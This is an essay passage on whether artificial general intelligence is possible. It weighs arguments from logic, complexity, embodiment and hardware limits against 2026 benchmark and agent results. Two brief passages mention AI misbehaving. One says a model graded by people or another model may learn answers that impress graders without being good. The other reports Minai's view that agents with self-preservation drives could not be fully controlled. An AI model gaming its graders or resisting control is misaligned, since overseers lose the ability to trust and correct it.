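The theorems do exclude some machines. No program can decide every mathematical question, predict what every other program will do, or learn every pattern from examples. Mueller complains that believers in AGI imagine a machine of limitless generality, and if any of them do, the theorems show that they are wrong. These limits apply even to a superintelligence, however much computing power it has, and a machine far cleverer than a code's designers might still find the code hard to break. But the usual definitions of AGI require a machine only to match people, who are subject to the same limits.

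Rice's theorem has a more practical consequence, because it rules out a universal safety check. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever do some forbidden thing, such as sending a confidential file outside a company. Real computers have finite memory, so in theory we could check a program by running it until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state. But this is impractical, because even 300 bits of memory have about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a phone has billions of bits.

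Engineers can still verify particular programs. They can write software in a restricted form that makes proofs manageable, check only what happens within a fixed number of steps, or use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". Each method gives up some generality to get a reliable answer. The limits on verification apply to a payroll system or a narrow medical AI just as they do to AGI. A regulator who wanted mathematical proof that an AI system was safe would therefore have to specify which property to prove and require developers to build the system so that a proof was possible.

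## Does general intelligence require a living body?

The theorems of logic and computing limit people as well as machines, so they can't show that people have something machines lack. Other sceptics look for the difference in biology. Some point to the brain's complexity, others to bodily skill or to the needs of a creature that has to keep itself alive.

### The brain as a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, claim that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. The first edition of their book came out in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and the second keeps the core argument. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, breaks it into steps, which are roughly these:

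1. AI applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the brain, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour.
4. Mathematics cannot provide such a model of a complex system.
5. Nobody can therefore engineer a machine with human-level intelligence, let alone a greater one.

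In the technical sense used here, the weather and the stock market are complex because their components change, energy or money keeps flowing in, and small disturbances grow. The solar system is fairly simple, since masses, positions and velocities are enough to work out where the planets will be in a century.

Simple arithmetic shows how small disturbances can have large effects. Take a number $x$ between 0 and 1, replace it with $4x(1-x)$, and repeat. Starting from 0.3, we get 0.84, then 0.5376, then 0.9943. If we start from 0.300001 instead, the results look the same at first, but the gap between the two sequences doubles on average at each step. After about 20 steps, the sequences no longer resemble each other. We can't measure every cell in a brain to six decimal places, so we shouldn't expect to predict in detail what a particular brain will do next month.

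Rapaport replies that "cannot" can mean either that we don't know how to model complex systems or that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith make the second claim and compare it to the unsolvability of the halting problem. Turing proved that result, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book. Their evidence is that known methods fail, and they often concede this in their wording, as when they write that complex systems escape "any known type of mathematical model". Smith says in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take a mathematical revolution more significant than the invention of calculus, and Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

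Rapaport also denies that engineers need to emulate the brain. Emulating a system means copying the steps that produce its behaviour, while simulating it means only producing the same behaviour. A program that alphabetises a list by swapping neighbouring names and one that splits the list and merges the sorted halves simulate each other without emulating each other. Most definitions of AGI require only the behaviour. And since people differ widely, a machine would only have to fall somewhere within the range of human ability, mistakes included. The book requires driverless cars to be as reliable as mathematical proof, whereas Rapaport would ask whether they have fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

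Landgrebe and Smith reply that even an approximate model of a complex system will fail because its errors grow exponentially. That is a good reason to distrust forecasts of a particular system, but Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, points out that building an AGI is a different task. We can build models that produce typical hurricanes, though we may never be able to predict to the minute when a particular one will reach land.

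The arithmetic rule illustrates the difference. Someone who knows the starting number to only six decimal places can't predict the hundredth result, but anyone can write a one-line program that produces sequences of this kind. From almost every starting number, a third of the values fall below 0.25 in the long run. An engineer who wanted a digital copy of a particular accountant would have to solve the forecasting problem, but one who wanted a competent digital accountant would not. The brain is a harder case because the rule's long-run averages are fixed and a complex system's are not.

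A defender could still argue that a machine must itself be complex to be intelligent. Simon doubts this, because the aim is human-level intelligence rather than human-level complexity. He also sees no clear reason why digital systems couldn't have all seven properties the book uses to define complexity. Some of his examples come from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules.

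| Property of complex systems | What it means | Simon's digital counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | Parts, and kinds of part, come and go | A neural network's parameters change during training |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of part interact in different ways | Different layers of a network do different jobs |
| Force overlay | Several basic physical forces act at once | Arguably present inside a simulated world such as the Game of Life |
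| Non-ergodicity | Averages do not reveal the path the system will take | Training can get stuck in one mediocre solution |
| Drivenness | An energy supply keeps the system from settling down | Arguably present inside a simulated world |
| Context-dependence | The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps changing | Language models weigh each word in the light of the words around it |
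| Chaos | Small differences grow into large ones | Nearly identical training runs can end in different solutions |

Some of these matches are loose. Forces in a simulated world are only simulated, and a language model can use context without changing the boundary between itself and its surroundings. Still, anyone who thinks that computers lack the necessary complexity has to explain which property matters and why its digital counterpart would not be enough.

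Landgrebe and Smith also argue that people cope with complex surroundings, but that an AGI could do so only by modelling them accurately, which they say is impossible. Simon questions whether people really do cope with hurricanes and stock market crashes. People get by with rough and often mistaken models, and the best hurricane models run on computers. If rough models are good enough for people, they may be good enough for machines too.

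The remaining claim, that present mathematics can't predict brains in detail, is probably true. But it would rule out AGI only if engineers had to predict a machine's behaviour before they could build it. Dog breeders produced sheepdogs without a theory of the canine brain, and engineers train neural networks without being able to predict everything the networks will do. Rapaport thinks that language models only appear to understand and that AGI will need other methods as well. But he regards AGI as an open research question, and the argument from complexity does not settle it.

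### Skill that does not follow rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised the modelling problem in the 1960s. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) quotes him as saying that "we do not know the equations of the physical processes in the brain", and that solving them would take prohibitively long even if we did. He is better known for an argument about skill, which he set out in a 1972 book, later revised as *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus drew on phenomenology, a philosophical tradition that starts from first-person experience.

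The AI programs that Dreyfus first criticised stored facts as symbols and applied explicit rules to them. He thought human skill was nothing like this. A learner driver may follow a rule about the speed at which to change gear, but an experienced one changes by feel and knows without thinking that an icy hill is different. We could add a rule for icy hills, but then we would need another to define "icy", and so on. *Rejecting Cognitivism* (2023) explains that Dreyfus believed driving and chess depend on gradual adaptation, with no explicit use of symbols.

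Dreyfus was largely right about programs of that kind. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) illustrates this with Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese story who cuts up an ox by feeling for the gaps between its joints. An engineer could never write out a rule for every combination of wrist angle, pressure and bone. Robotics made its breakthroughs when robots began to learn by trial and error or by imitation.

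That success is a problem for anyone who uses Dreyfus's argument against computers in general. A trained robot still runs on a digital computer, which follows rules exactly, but those rules are for multiplying and adding numbers, not for moving joints or crossing icy hills. The skill lies in millions of numerical settings that training has gradually adjusted, which is close to what Dreyfus said about habits. So a computer can have a skill that nobody can state as rules, even though it only follows rules.

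Dreyfus had another objection that applies to neural networks too. A network will generalise as people do only if its inductive bias leads it to treat the same things as similar. A thirsty creature with hands would group a mug with a wine glass, although the mug is shaped more like a flowerpot. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, argued that a network could learn such associations from its own experience only if it had human-like needs and a human-like body.

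Today's language models learn many of these associations from text written by people with bodies, so a model can learn that mugs and glasses serve the same purpose without using either. This works less well for knowledge that people seldom write down, such as how firmly to grip an egg. Dreyfus's objection is therefore most persuasive for physical skill, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out of their definition of AGI.

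Some philosophers have extended his criticism to language models. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) accepts that deep learning avoids the trap of explicit rules, but objects that a network only calculates which words are relevant to one another and doesn't care about any of them. Caring may matter a great deal to what a mind is, but this objection doesn't identify a task at which calculation fails. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) does identify one, arguing that models will produce fluent falsehoods because they imitate the relations between words without any grounding in the world. This claim can be tested, because if such errors become much rarer in models that still have no bodies, the lack of a body can't be the main cause.

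Machines may be able to match a human skill without working the way humans do, as chess shows. Dreyfus may well have been right that grandmasters rely on trained intuition, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching millions of positions a second.

### New uses for a screwdriver

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that living things can find new uses for objects and that no algorithm can. They call these possible uses affordances. A screwdriver is for tightening screws, but people also use one to open paint tins, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows. Nobody could list every use, because new goals and situations keep creating more. One use also does not follow logically from another. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight, for example, does not tell us that we could crack a coconut on one of its corners.

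The argument has three premises. General intelligence includes the ability to discover new uses for objects, these uses can't be listed in advance, and an algorithm can work only with the objects, properties and operations its program defines in advance. It follows that no algorithm can be generally intelligent. Roli and colleagues compare a program to a box of Lego bricks. The bricks allow a vast number of combinations, but only of the pieces supplied, whereas a person can use scissors and sticky tape to make pieces of any shape.

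The premise about algorithms is the weak one. Nobody can list all the sentences of English, but a short program can generate endlessly many of them, including ones that nobody has ever said. A program needs a way to produce and judge possibilities, which doesn't require a list of them. For example, a gardener who wants to stop a tomato plant from falling over and has only a screwdriver can use it as a stake, because it is long, stiff and narrow enough to push into soil. She can work this out from the screwdriver's properties and the demands of her goal, without having seen anyone do it before.

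Roli and colleagues accept that a program could do the same if it already had the relevant facts, such as that coconuts are breakable and that engine blocks have hard corners. So the dispute is about whether a system can acquire such facts without a programmer who foresaw the need for them. A language model can, because it learns facts about steel, soil and tomato plants from text on almost every subject, without anyone giving it a catalogue of properties. It can output any string of words, so its possible outputs already include every use that anyone could describe. The difficulty is picking out the few good ideas from an astronomical number of useless ones.

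Roli and colleagues anticipate this reply, arguing that the training data and the learning method still limit a network implicitly, and that its designers choose the measure of success. That is true, but a limit as loose as "any string of words" excludes very little. Genes and sense organs set limits of this sort on human brains too.

Their better example is about relevance. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut with only an engine block. By bumping into things at random, it could learn that the block is hard and sharp, but it wouldn't know that these properties mattered. It might also need to take several steps in the right order, with no sign of progress until the coconut broke. This would be a real difficulty for a robot that starts from nothing, but one that had learned from text or video how people crack nuts with stones would have a good idea of what to look for. If that learning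 means its solution isn't new, the same is true for a person who once watched someone crack a nut.

Roli and colleagues also argue that a computer's output, however surprising, always follows from its program and inputs. If that rules out real novelty, people might not be capable of it either, because their behaviour may follow from the state of their brains and surroundings. Roli and colleagues deny this and conclude that organisms are not computers. But that conclusion depends on the premise that algorithms can't find new uses, so it can't be used to defend that premise. They add that nothing an AI does stems from an internal history of its own. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replies that a language model's trained weights are such a history.

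Their conclusion applies only if general intelligence includes choosing one's own goals, and they hold that only self-maintaining organisms can have goals. They allow that computers may achieve "quite impressive and general abilities" without this, and that engineers might get further with robots made from living cells. Jaeger (2023), writing alone, calls true AGI "extremely unlikely" in the current framework and distinguishes it from "mere mimicry". In Brain Inspired's *Agency and the Cyborg Myth* (2026), he says that organisms differ from AI in being able to judge which problems are relevant. A machine without that ability could still solve almost any problem a person gave it, and so meet several of the usual definitions of general intelligence.

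### Staying alive as a standard of success

Mueller, who considers AGI a myth, connects intelligence to survival more directly. In his view, general competence comes from the needs of staying alive, which also set the standard for success. A hungry fox doesn't need anyone to tell it that catching a rabbit is better than missing one. Its need for food ties many abilities together, because it gives the fox a reason to hunt, remember good hunting grounds and avoid injury. A computer has no such need, so somebody else has to decide what counts as doing well.

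This plausibly explains why animals are intelligent, but it doesn't show that a standard of success must come from survival, or that one supplied from outside must be narrow. A language model learns by predicting the next word in text on nearly every subject. That is a single standard, but meeting it well requires some knowledge of law, cookery, grammar and chemistry. Human ability isn't closely tied to survival either, since people can learn number theory, which few have needed to stay alive. Mueller could reply that mathematics is a by-product of abilities that did help our ancestors survive. But then general competence can extend far beyond the needs that produced it, which makes it harder to argue that it requires those needs.

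Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, starts from a similar view of intelligence but reaches a different conclusion. He defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment productively and creatively in almost all situations, including very new ones. He thinks this requires internal drives, the most basic of which is self-preservation. But he expects engineers to be able to build agents with such drives, in physical or virtual form, and warns that people could never fully control them. So even if Mueller is right that competence depends on needs, he must also show that a machine can't have needs or something that serves the same function.

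Minai's claim that drives are necessary is open to doubt. He says that a robot waiter without self-motivation and the other attributes of general intelligence would be worse than useless, because it would keep making bad choices and asking for instructions. Yet AI agents already carry out long programming and research tasks for people without anything like hunger or a fear of death. These agents have shortcomings, and drives might help with some of them, but nobody has shown that a lack of drives is the cause.

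### Understanding and performance

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle described a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the symbols and passes back the ones the book prescribes, and the answers are so good that the people outside believe someone in the room speaks Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because the man runs one without understanding Chinese. A common reply is that the whole system of man, book and room understands Chinese. Either way, Searle assumes that the answers are good, so his argument is no reason to think that a machine couldn't match people at every cognitive task.

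### The argument from the physical brain

The general reply to all these sceptics is that a brain is a physical object and produces general intelligence, so some physical systems can be generally intelligent. Evolution produced brains by variation and selection, without any theory of how they would work, so engineers may not need a complete theory either. A machine also doesn't have to work like a brain to perform as well as one. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin on this: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

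The reply assumes that nothing non-physical contributes to thought, and most of these sceptics would agree. Searle called our bodies and brains machines, and Dreyfus saw no reason in principle why people couldn't build an intelligent agent out of components sufficiently like our own. But they doubted that running a program on a digital computer would be enough. The existence of brains doesn't settle that, because every brain we know of is alive.

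To extend the argument from brains to computers, we must also assume that a computer can reproduce whatever matters for intelligent behaviour accurately and affordably enough. The known laws of physics seem to let computers simulate physical processes as closely as we like, given enough time and memory, but nobody has proved that this holds for everything in the brain, and Penrose denies it. Some people object that a simulation isn't the real thing, since a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Rapaport replies that information processing is different. A simulated pocket calculator really does add, and if a simulated brain worked out a plan for a bridge, engineers could build from it.

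The fact that evolution produced intelligence doesn't tell us how hard intelligence is to produce, because it may have taken luck as well as time. Even if intelligent life arose on only one planet in a trillion, any creatures asking how it arose would live on that planet. New Caledonian crows can solve problems, and their last common ancestor with us lived more than 300 million years ago, which suggests that at least the early steps toward intelligence didn't depend on rare luck. We have no comparable evidence about the step to human-level language and science, which happened once.

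The comparison with flight has limits too. Aeroplanes are faster than birds and carry more, but they can't land on a twig, find their own food or heal a damaged wing. Engineers matched birds only at the parts of flight that people wanted. Similarly, a computer that plays chess or writes programs shows that those tasks don't require a living brain, but whether other human tasks require one has to be checked task by task.

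## How general are the AI systems of 2026?

Test results can bear on one argument made by Milton Mueller, who calls AGI a myth. Drawing on Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, he argues that a machine can teach itself only where success has a clear criterion. A chess program can improve by playing against itself because the rules determine who won, but no rule determines whether someone has chosen a good research topic or brought up a child well. Mueller concludes that an open-ended learner, a machine that could teach itself anything, is impossible.

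### Training on answers that a computer can check

The best systems do owe much of their recent progress to clear criteria. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text. They then train it further by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which success makes the behaviour that led to it more likely. A common version works like this:

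1. Give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as an equation with a known solution or a piece of code that must pass certain tests.
2. Let the model make several attempts, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. Run the check and give each attempt a mark, $r_i$, of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Subtract the group's average mark, $\bar{r}$, from each attempt's own mark to get $A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$.
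5. Adjust the model's numerical settings so that the steps in attempts with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and the steps in the others less likely.

If 4 attempts out of 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs a reliable check and problems that the model can sometimes solve.

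Where no program can check the answer, developers ask people or another model to grade it. Graders disagree, and a model may learn to produce answers that impress them but aren't good. Mueller's argument therefore predicts strong results where answers are easy to check and weak results elsewhere. His conclusion that an open-ended learner is impossible also requires that skills learned on checkable tasks don't carry over to other tasks. That claim about training could be false.

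### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games on a grid. Players are not told the rules or the aim, so they have to experiment, work out what counts as winning and plan how to get there. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation tried the games on about 500 members of the public. Its human baseline is the median number of actions among those who finished a level. People can solve every game, but the score also depends on how few actions a player needs. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent.

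The best model scored 0.50 per cent when the test came out. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one piece of test software and 99.9 per cent with another.

Software of this kind, called a harness, shows the model the state of the game, carries out the action it chooses and controls what it sees on the next turn. ARC Prize's Standard harness keeps the notes the model writes for itself but discards the private reasoning behind each move, so the model has to reconstruct that reasoning from its notes. The version OpenAI examined in July also dropped the oldest part of the record once the total exceeded 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own memory management, keeps the reasoning and condenses the record when it gets too long.

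| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning switched off in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. It also criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in that harness, which is still eight times Sol's score. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5, which officially scored 30.16 per cent, completed every level with the company's own harness. That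 is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it is consistent with the harness having a large effect on scores.

The Standard harness is better for comparing one company's model with another's. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since people remember their thoughts from one move to the next. ARC Prize nevertheless believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

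In the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had wrongly expected models to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. Astra also invented a compact notation for recording where objects were and which moves had to come next.

These results show that today's systems can do more than repeat solutions they have already seen. They are weaker evidence against Mueller's argument, because each game has an aim, even though the player has to discover it, and a computer can tell when the player has reached it. Developers can also build any number of similar games and train systems on them. ARC Prize gives a related reason for not calling Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its games have fixed rules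 and definite endings, unlike most of the world.

### Mathematics and office work

Mathematics fits Mueller's prediction well. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* lists the results OpenAI published for Astra, including 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of expert-level problems. In the same list, Astra scored much lower on more ordinary work, with 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which covers programming and running computer systems by typed commands, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, in which an agent has to complete business tasks across several applications.

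The low scores suggest that a clear criterion for success isn't enough to make a task easy for AI systems. A program can check whether an agent has repaired a server or copied an order into the right spreadsheet, so these jobs are probably hard for other reasons, such as the number of steps and the many small differences between offices' software. Factual recall is also easy to check, but it remains unreliable. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the best model on one test of recall scored 54 on a scale from −100 to +100.

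Independent results for Astra were also less impressive than OpenAI's. According to Live Science, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it the same overall score as Sol and found that it had fallen in the rankings on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Such tests come closest to OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is about economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of such work.

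Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, accuse the industry of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with slightly different settings until a high score appears. They were commenting on figures that OpenAI changed around the launch, including Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, which went from 98.6 per cent in a draft for journalists to 99.9 per cent on the website. ARC Prize reported both scores, for different amounts of reasoning, so in this case the choice of setting added only 1.3 points, far less than the choice of harness did.

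Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that high benchmark scores can make a system look more capable than it is in use. Benchmarks favour tasks that people can specify precisely and computers can grade, and these are also the easiest tasks to train on. Benchmarks can also understate ability, because testers often allow systems little time and money.

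### Research without a known answer

Many of the same researchers then tested agents on work that no program can grade. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model can handle. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings.

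Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, extra computing power for experiments and full internet access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. One received 2 out of 6, a "Reject", and the other 1, a "Strong Reject".

The agents did all the engineering without human help, except that the researchers had to fix a fault in the harness. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had predicted how the engineering would go had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

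The agents failed at deciding what was worth doing. Their first ideas resembled the human authors' ideas, but the agents abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. The other tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data and found that they didn't work. It concluded that no such signal existed, which one reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

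Engineering usually has a clear criterion, which is whether the code runs, but there is no such test for a promising idea. Mueller would predict this much. But the agents also broke explicit rules. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which a program can check and which alone would have disqualified them.

A second finding suggests a way around his argument. Each agent could send its draft to a separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts as the reward in training, and research would then have a criterion of success. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers have that ability, since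 both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

The study covers only two papers. The graders had already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that a machine had written the papers. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, but nobody in the study tested Astra. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the study, is "very open" to the possibility that the limits on judgment and creativity will shift quickly. Most people couldn't write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in six days either, so the rejections don't show that the agents fall below ordinary human ability.

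### Do these results amount to general intelligence?

In a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that general intelligence has already arrived. As Johnson summarises the argument for the University of California, they require breadth across many subjects and depth within them. They don't require perfection, because no person is perfect, or a body, because Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. They then look for three increasingly demanding levels of evidence, as we might with a person: conversation, expert work such as winning olympiad medals and solving doctoral-level problems, and revolutionary discoveries. They conclude that current models have reached the second level, and that few people ever reach the third.

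Chen and colleagues are right that critics often demand more of machines than of people. They also complain about sceptics who respond to each success by predicting failure at the next task. But an olympiad medal is good evidence of general ability in a person because human abilities tend to go together. A teenager who wins one can almost certainly learn to process an invoice. Astra scored 98 per cent in expert mathematics but 41.4 per cent in business tasks, so the same inference seems much less safe for machines. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, adds that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A system could be intelligent in a broad sense and still fall well short of people at many tasks.

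Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford made a similar case in 2023. Agüera y Arcas now tells Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains much wider abilities. Some people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, but in a language model, skill with words and skill at reasoning are not separate. If Agüera y Arcas is right, Mueller's premise that learning needs a clear criterion could be true and his conclusion still false, because predicting the next word is a clear criterion. Learning to predict the next word would explain a model's breadth, but not how good the model will be at any particular job.

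Sceptics put more weight on what these systems can't do. Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data but badly on others. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, is confident that people will find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but by that standard a single trivial failure would disqualify a machine that could do every paid job. His stronger point is that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, adaptation to new problems.

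Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark and only does things for him that he could do himself, though it does them faster. This is an odd complaint about AGI, because Goertzel is an expert, and a machine that could do everything he can would match a very capable person. His remark counts against AGI only if he can do much that Astra can't, and creative research may be an example.

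Another objection, made in the forum post *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, is that a large set of skills learned inefficiently is not general intelligence. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 weakens this objection, since it worked out new games in fewer moves than most people. But it could do so only after training on far more text than anyone could read, so whether it learns efficiently depends on whether we count that training as part of the learning.

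On the evidence so far, the leading systems are general in that they can attempt almost any task involving words, code or pictures, but they don't yet match people across that whole range. It is hard to call them narrow, but whether they count as AGI depends on the definition.

### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who spent more than a decade leading AI research at Meta, thinks that machines can reach human-level intelligence but that language models can't. One of his arguments is about accumulating errors. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Suppose that each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off course and that the model can never get back. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is still right is then

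$$P(\text{right}) = (1-e)^n$$

If each token has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being right, and one of 1,000 tokens has about a 0.004 per cent chance. This calculation does not describe today's systems, because some agents can work for days.

The formula relies on a weak assumption, that the model can never recover from a mistake. Models now write out their reasoning and often find mistakes in it. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, a new result seemed to overturn the agent's main finding, until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Mistakes still build up, as when the agents kept following a poor research plan, but more slowly than the formula implies.

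LeCun also argues that text contains too little about the physical world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If her eyes send her brain two million bytes a second, she has taken in about $10^{14}$ bytes. LeCun compares this with all the text used to train a large language model. She has also learned, mostly without reading, that cups fall and that people still exist when they leave the room.

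Video might supply what text leaves out, but it is harder to learn from. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that text comes in separate units, so a model can give a probability to each possible next token. Images don't divide as naturally, and even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has $2^{100}$ possible versions, or about $10^{30}$. LeCun therefore wants models to predict an abstract description of what will happen next. When a cup slides off a table, such a model would predict that the cup will fall and probably break, without predicting the position of every fragment.

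ARC Prize's observations count against the strongest version of his case. Astra built working models of unfamiliar games, including how objects interacted and what each action would do. But those games are tiny and follow fixed rules, unlike a kitchen. In the physical world, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate. That is useful work, but the robot still failed about once in 25 attempts, and a production line is much more orderly than a home.

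If LeCun is right, current methods cannot produce AGI, but another kind of system could. His argument is also consistent with language models taking over a great deal of office work, which seldom requires physical skill.

### Learning that lasts

Several confident claims about what these systems can't do have proved wrong. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 got only about one in ten five-digit additions right, and critics treated weakness at arithmetic as a sign that language models couldn't reason. Later models now solve expert-level problems. Results in 2026 also disproved the expectations that models would need far more moves than people in unfamiliar games and that agents would get stuck on routine engineering.

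The lack of lasting learning has been a more persistent limitation. A person changes after a month in a new job, but a language model's numerical settings normally change only during training, not during use. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* describes continual learning, in which a system would never stop training, as one of the problems researchers still have to solve. Astra can learn a game while it plays, but what it learns stays in the record of that session, so it has to start again if someone deletes the record.

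Developers can partly make up for this by saving notes and feeding them back to the model. The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent shows how much this can help in a short game. It is much less clear whether it would be enough for a job that takes years to learn. An experienced nurse could write down a lot of what she knows, but a new colleague who read her notes every morning would not be as good a nurse.

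## Could AGI be possible and still never be built?

Even if nothing in logic or biology rules out AGI, people might never build it, just as nobody has dug a railway tunnel under the Atlantic. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that the chips behind recent progress have almost stopped improving. Others expect electricity, training data or money to run short first, and some hope that governments or companies will choose to stop development.

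### Chips and memory

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them, and Dettmers thinks this step is the main constraint. Smaller transistors make calculation much more efficient, but data still have to travel across the chip, and they travel farther when the memory is bigger. He says memory already takes up almost all the area of a modern chip. A manufacturer could easily add more calculating circuits, but they would mostly sit idle until data arrived.

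To write one token, a chip running a language model has to read all the numerical settings the model uses for that token. Suppose there are 100 billion settings of one byte each, and the chip can read 8 trillion bytes and perform 4,000 trillion operations a second. Reading limits it to 80 tokens a second for a single user. The calculation takes about two operations per setting, so the chip's arithmetic circuits could handle 20,000 tokens a second and are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Serving many users at once reduces this idle time, because the chip can read each setting once and use it for all of them.

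Storing each number in fewer bits helps too. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the data to be read to a quarter, but engineers can't keep repeating this, since 4 bits can represent only 16 values. Dettmers calls such improvements one-off features. He believes the performance of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, peaked relative to cost around 2018, and that gains since then have come from one-off features. He expects better ways of connecting chips in racks to run out in 2026 or 2027.

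The end of cheaper computing would matter because, in his view, steady progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources. Researchers at OpenAI found a relationship of this kind for language models in 2020:

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Here $L$ measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and $C$ is the computing power used to train it. Halving $L$ takes about a million ($2^{20}$) times as much computing power. Dettmers argues that companies could once manage such increases with modest growth in spending, because chips were improving exponentially. Now spending has to grow exponentially too, and he estimated that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

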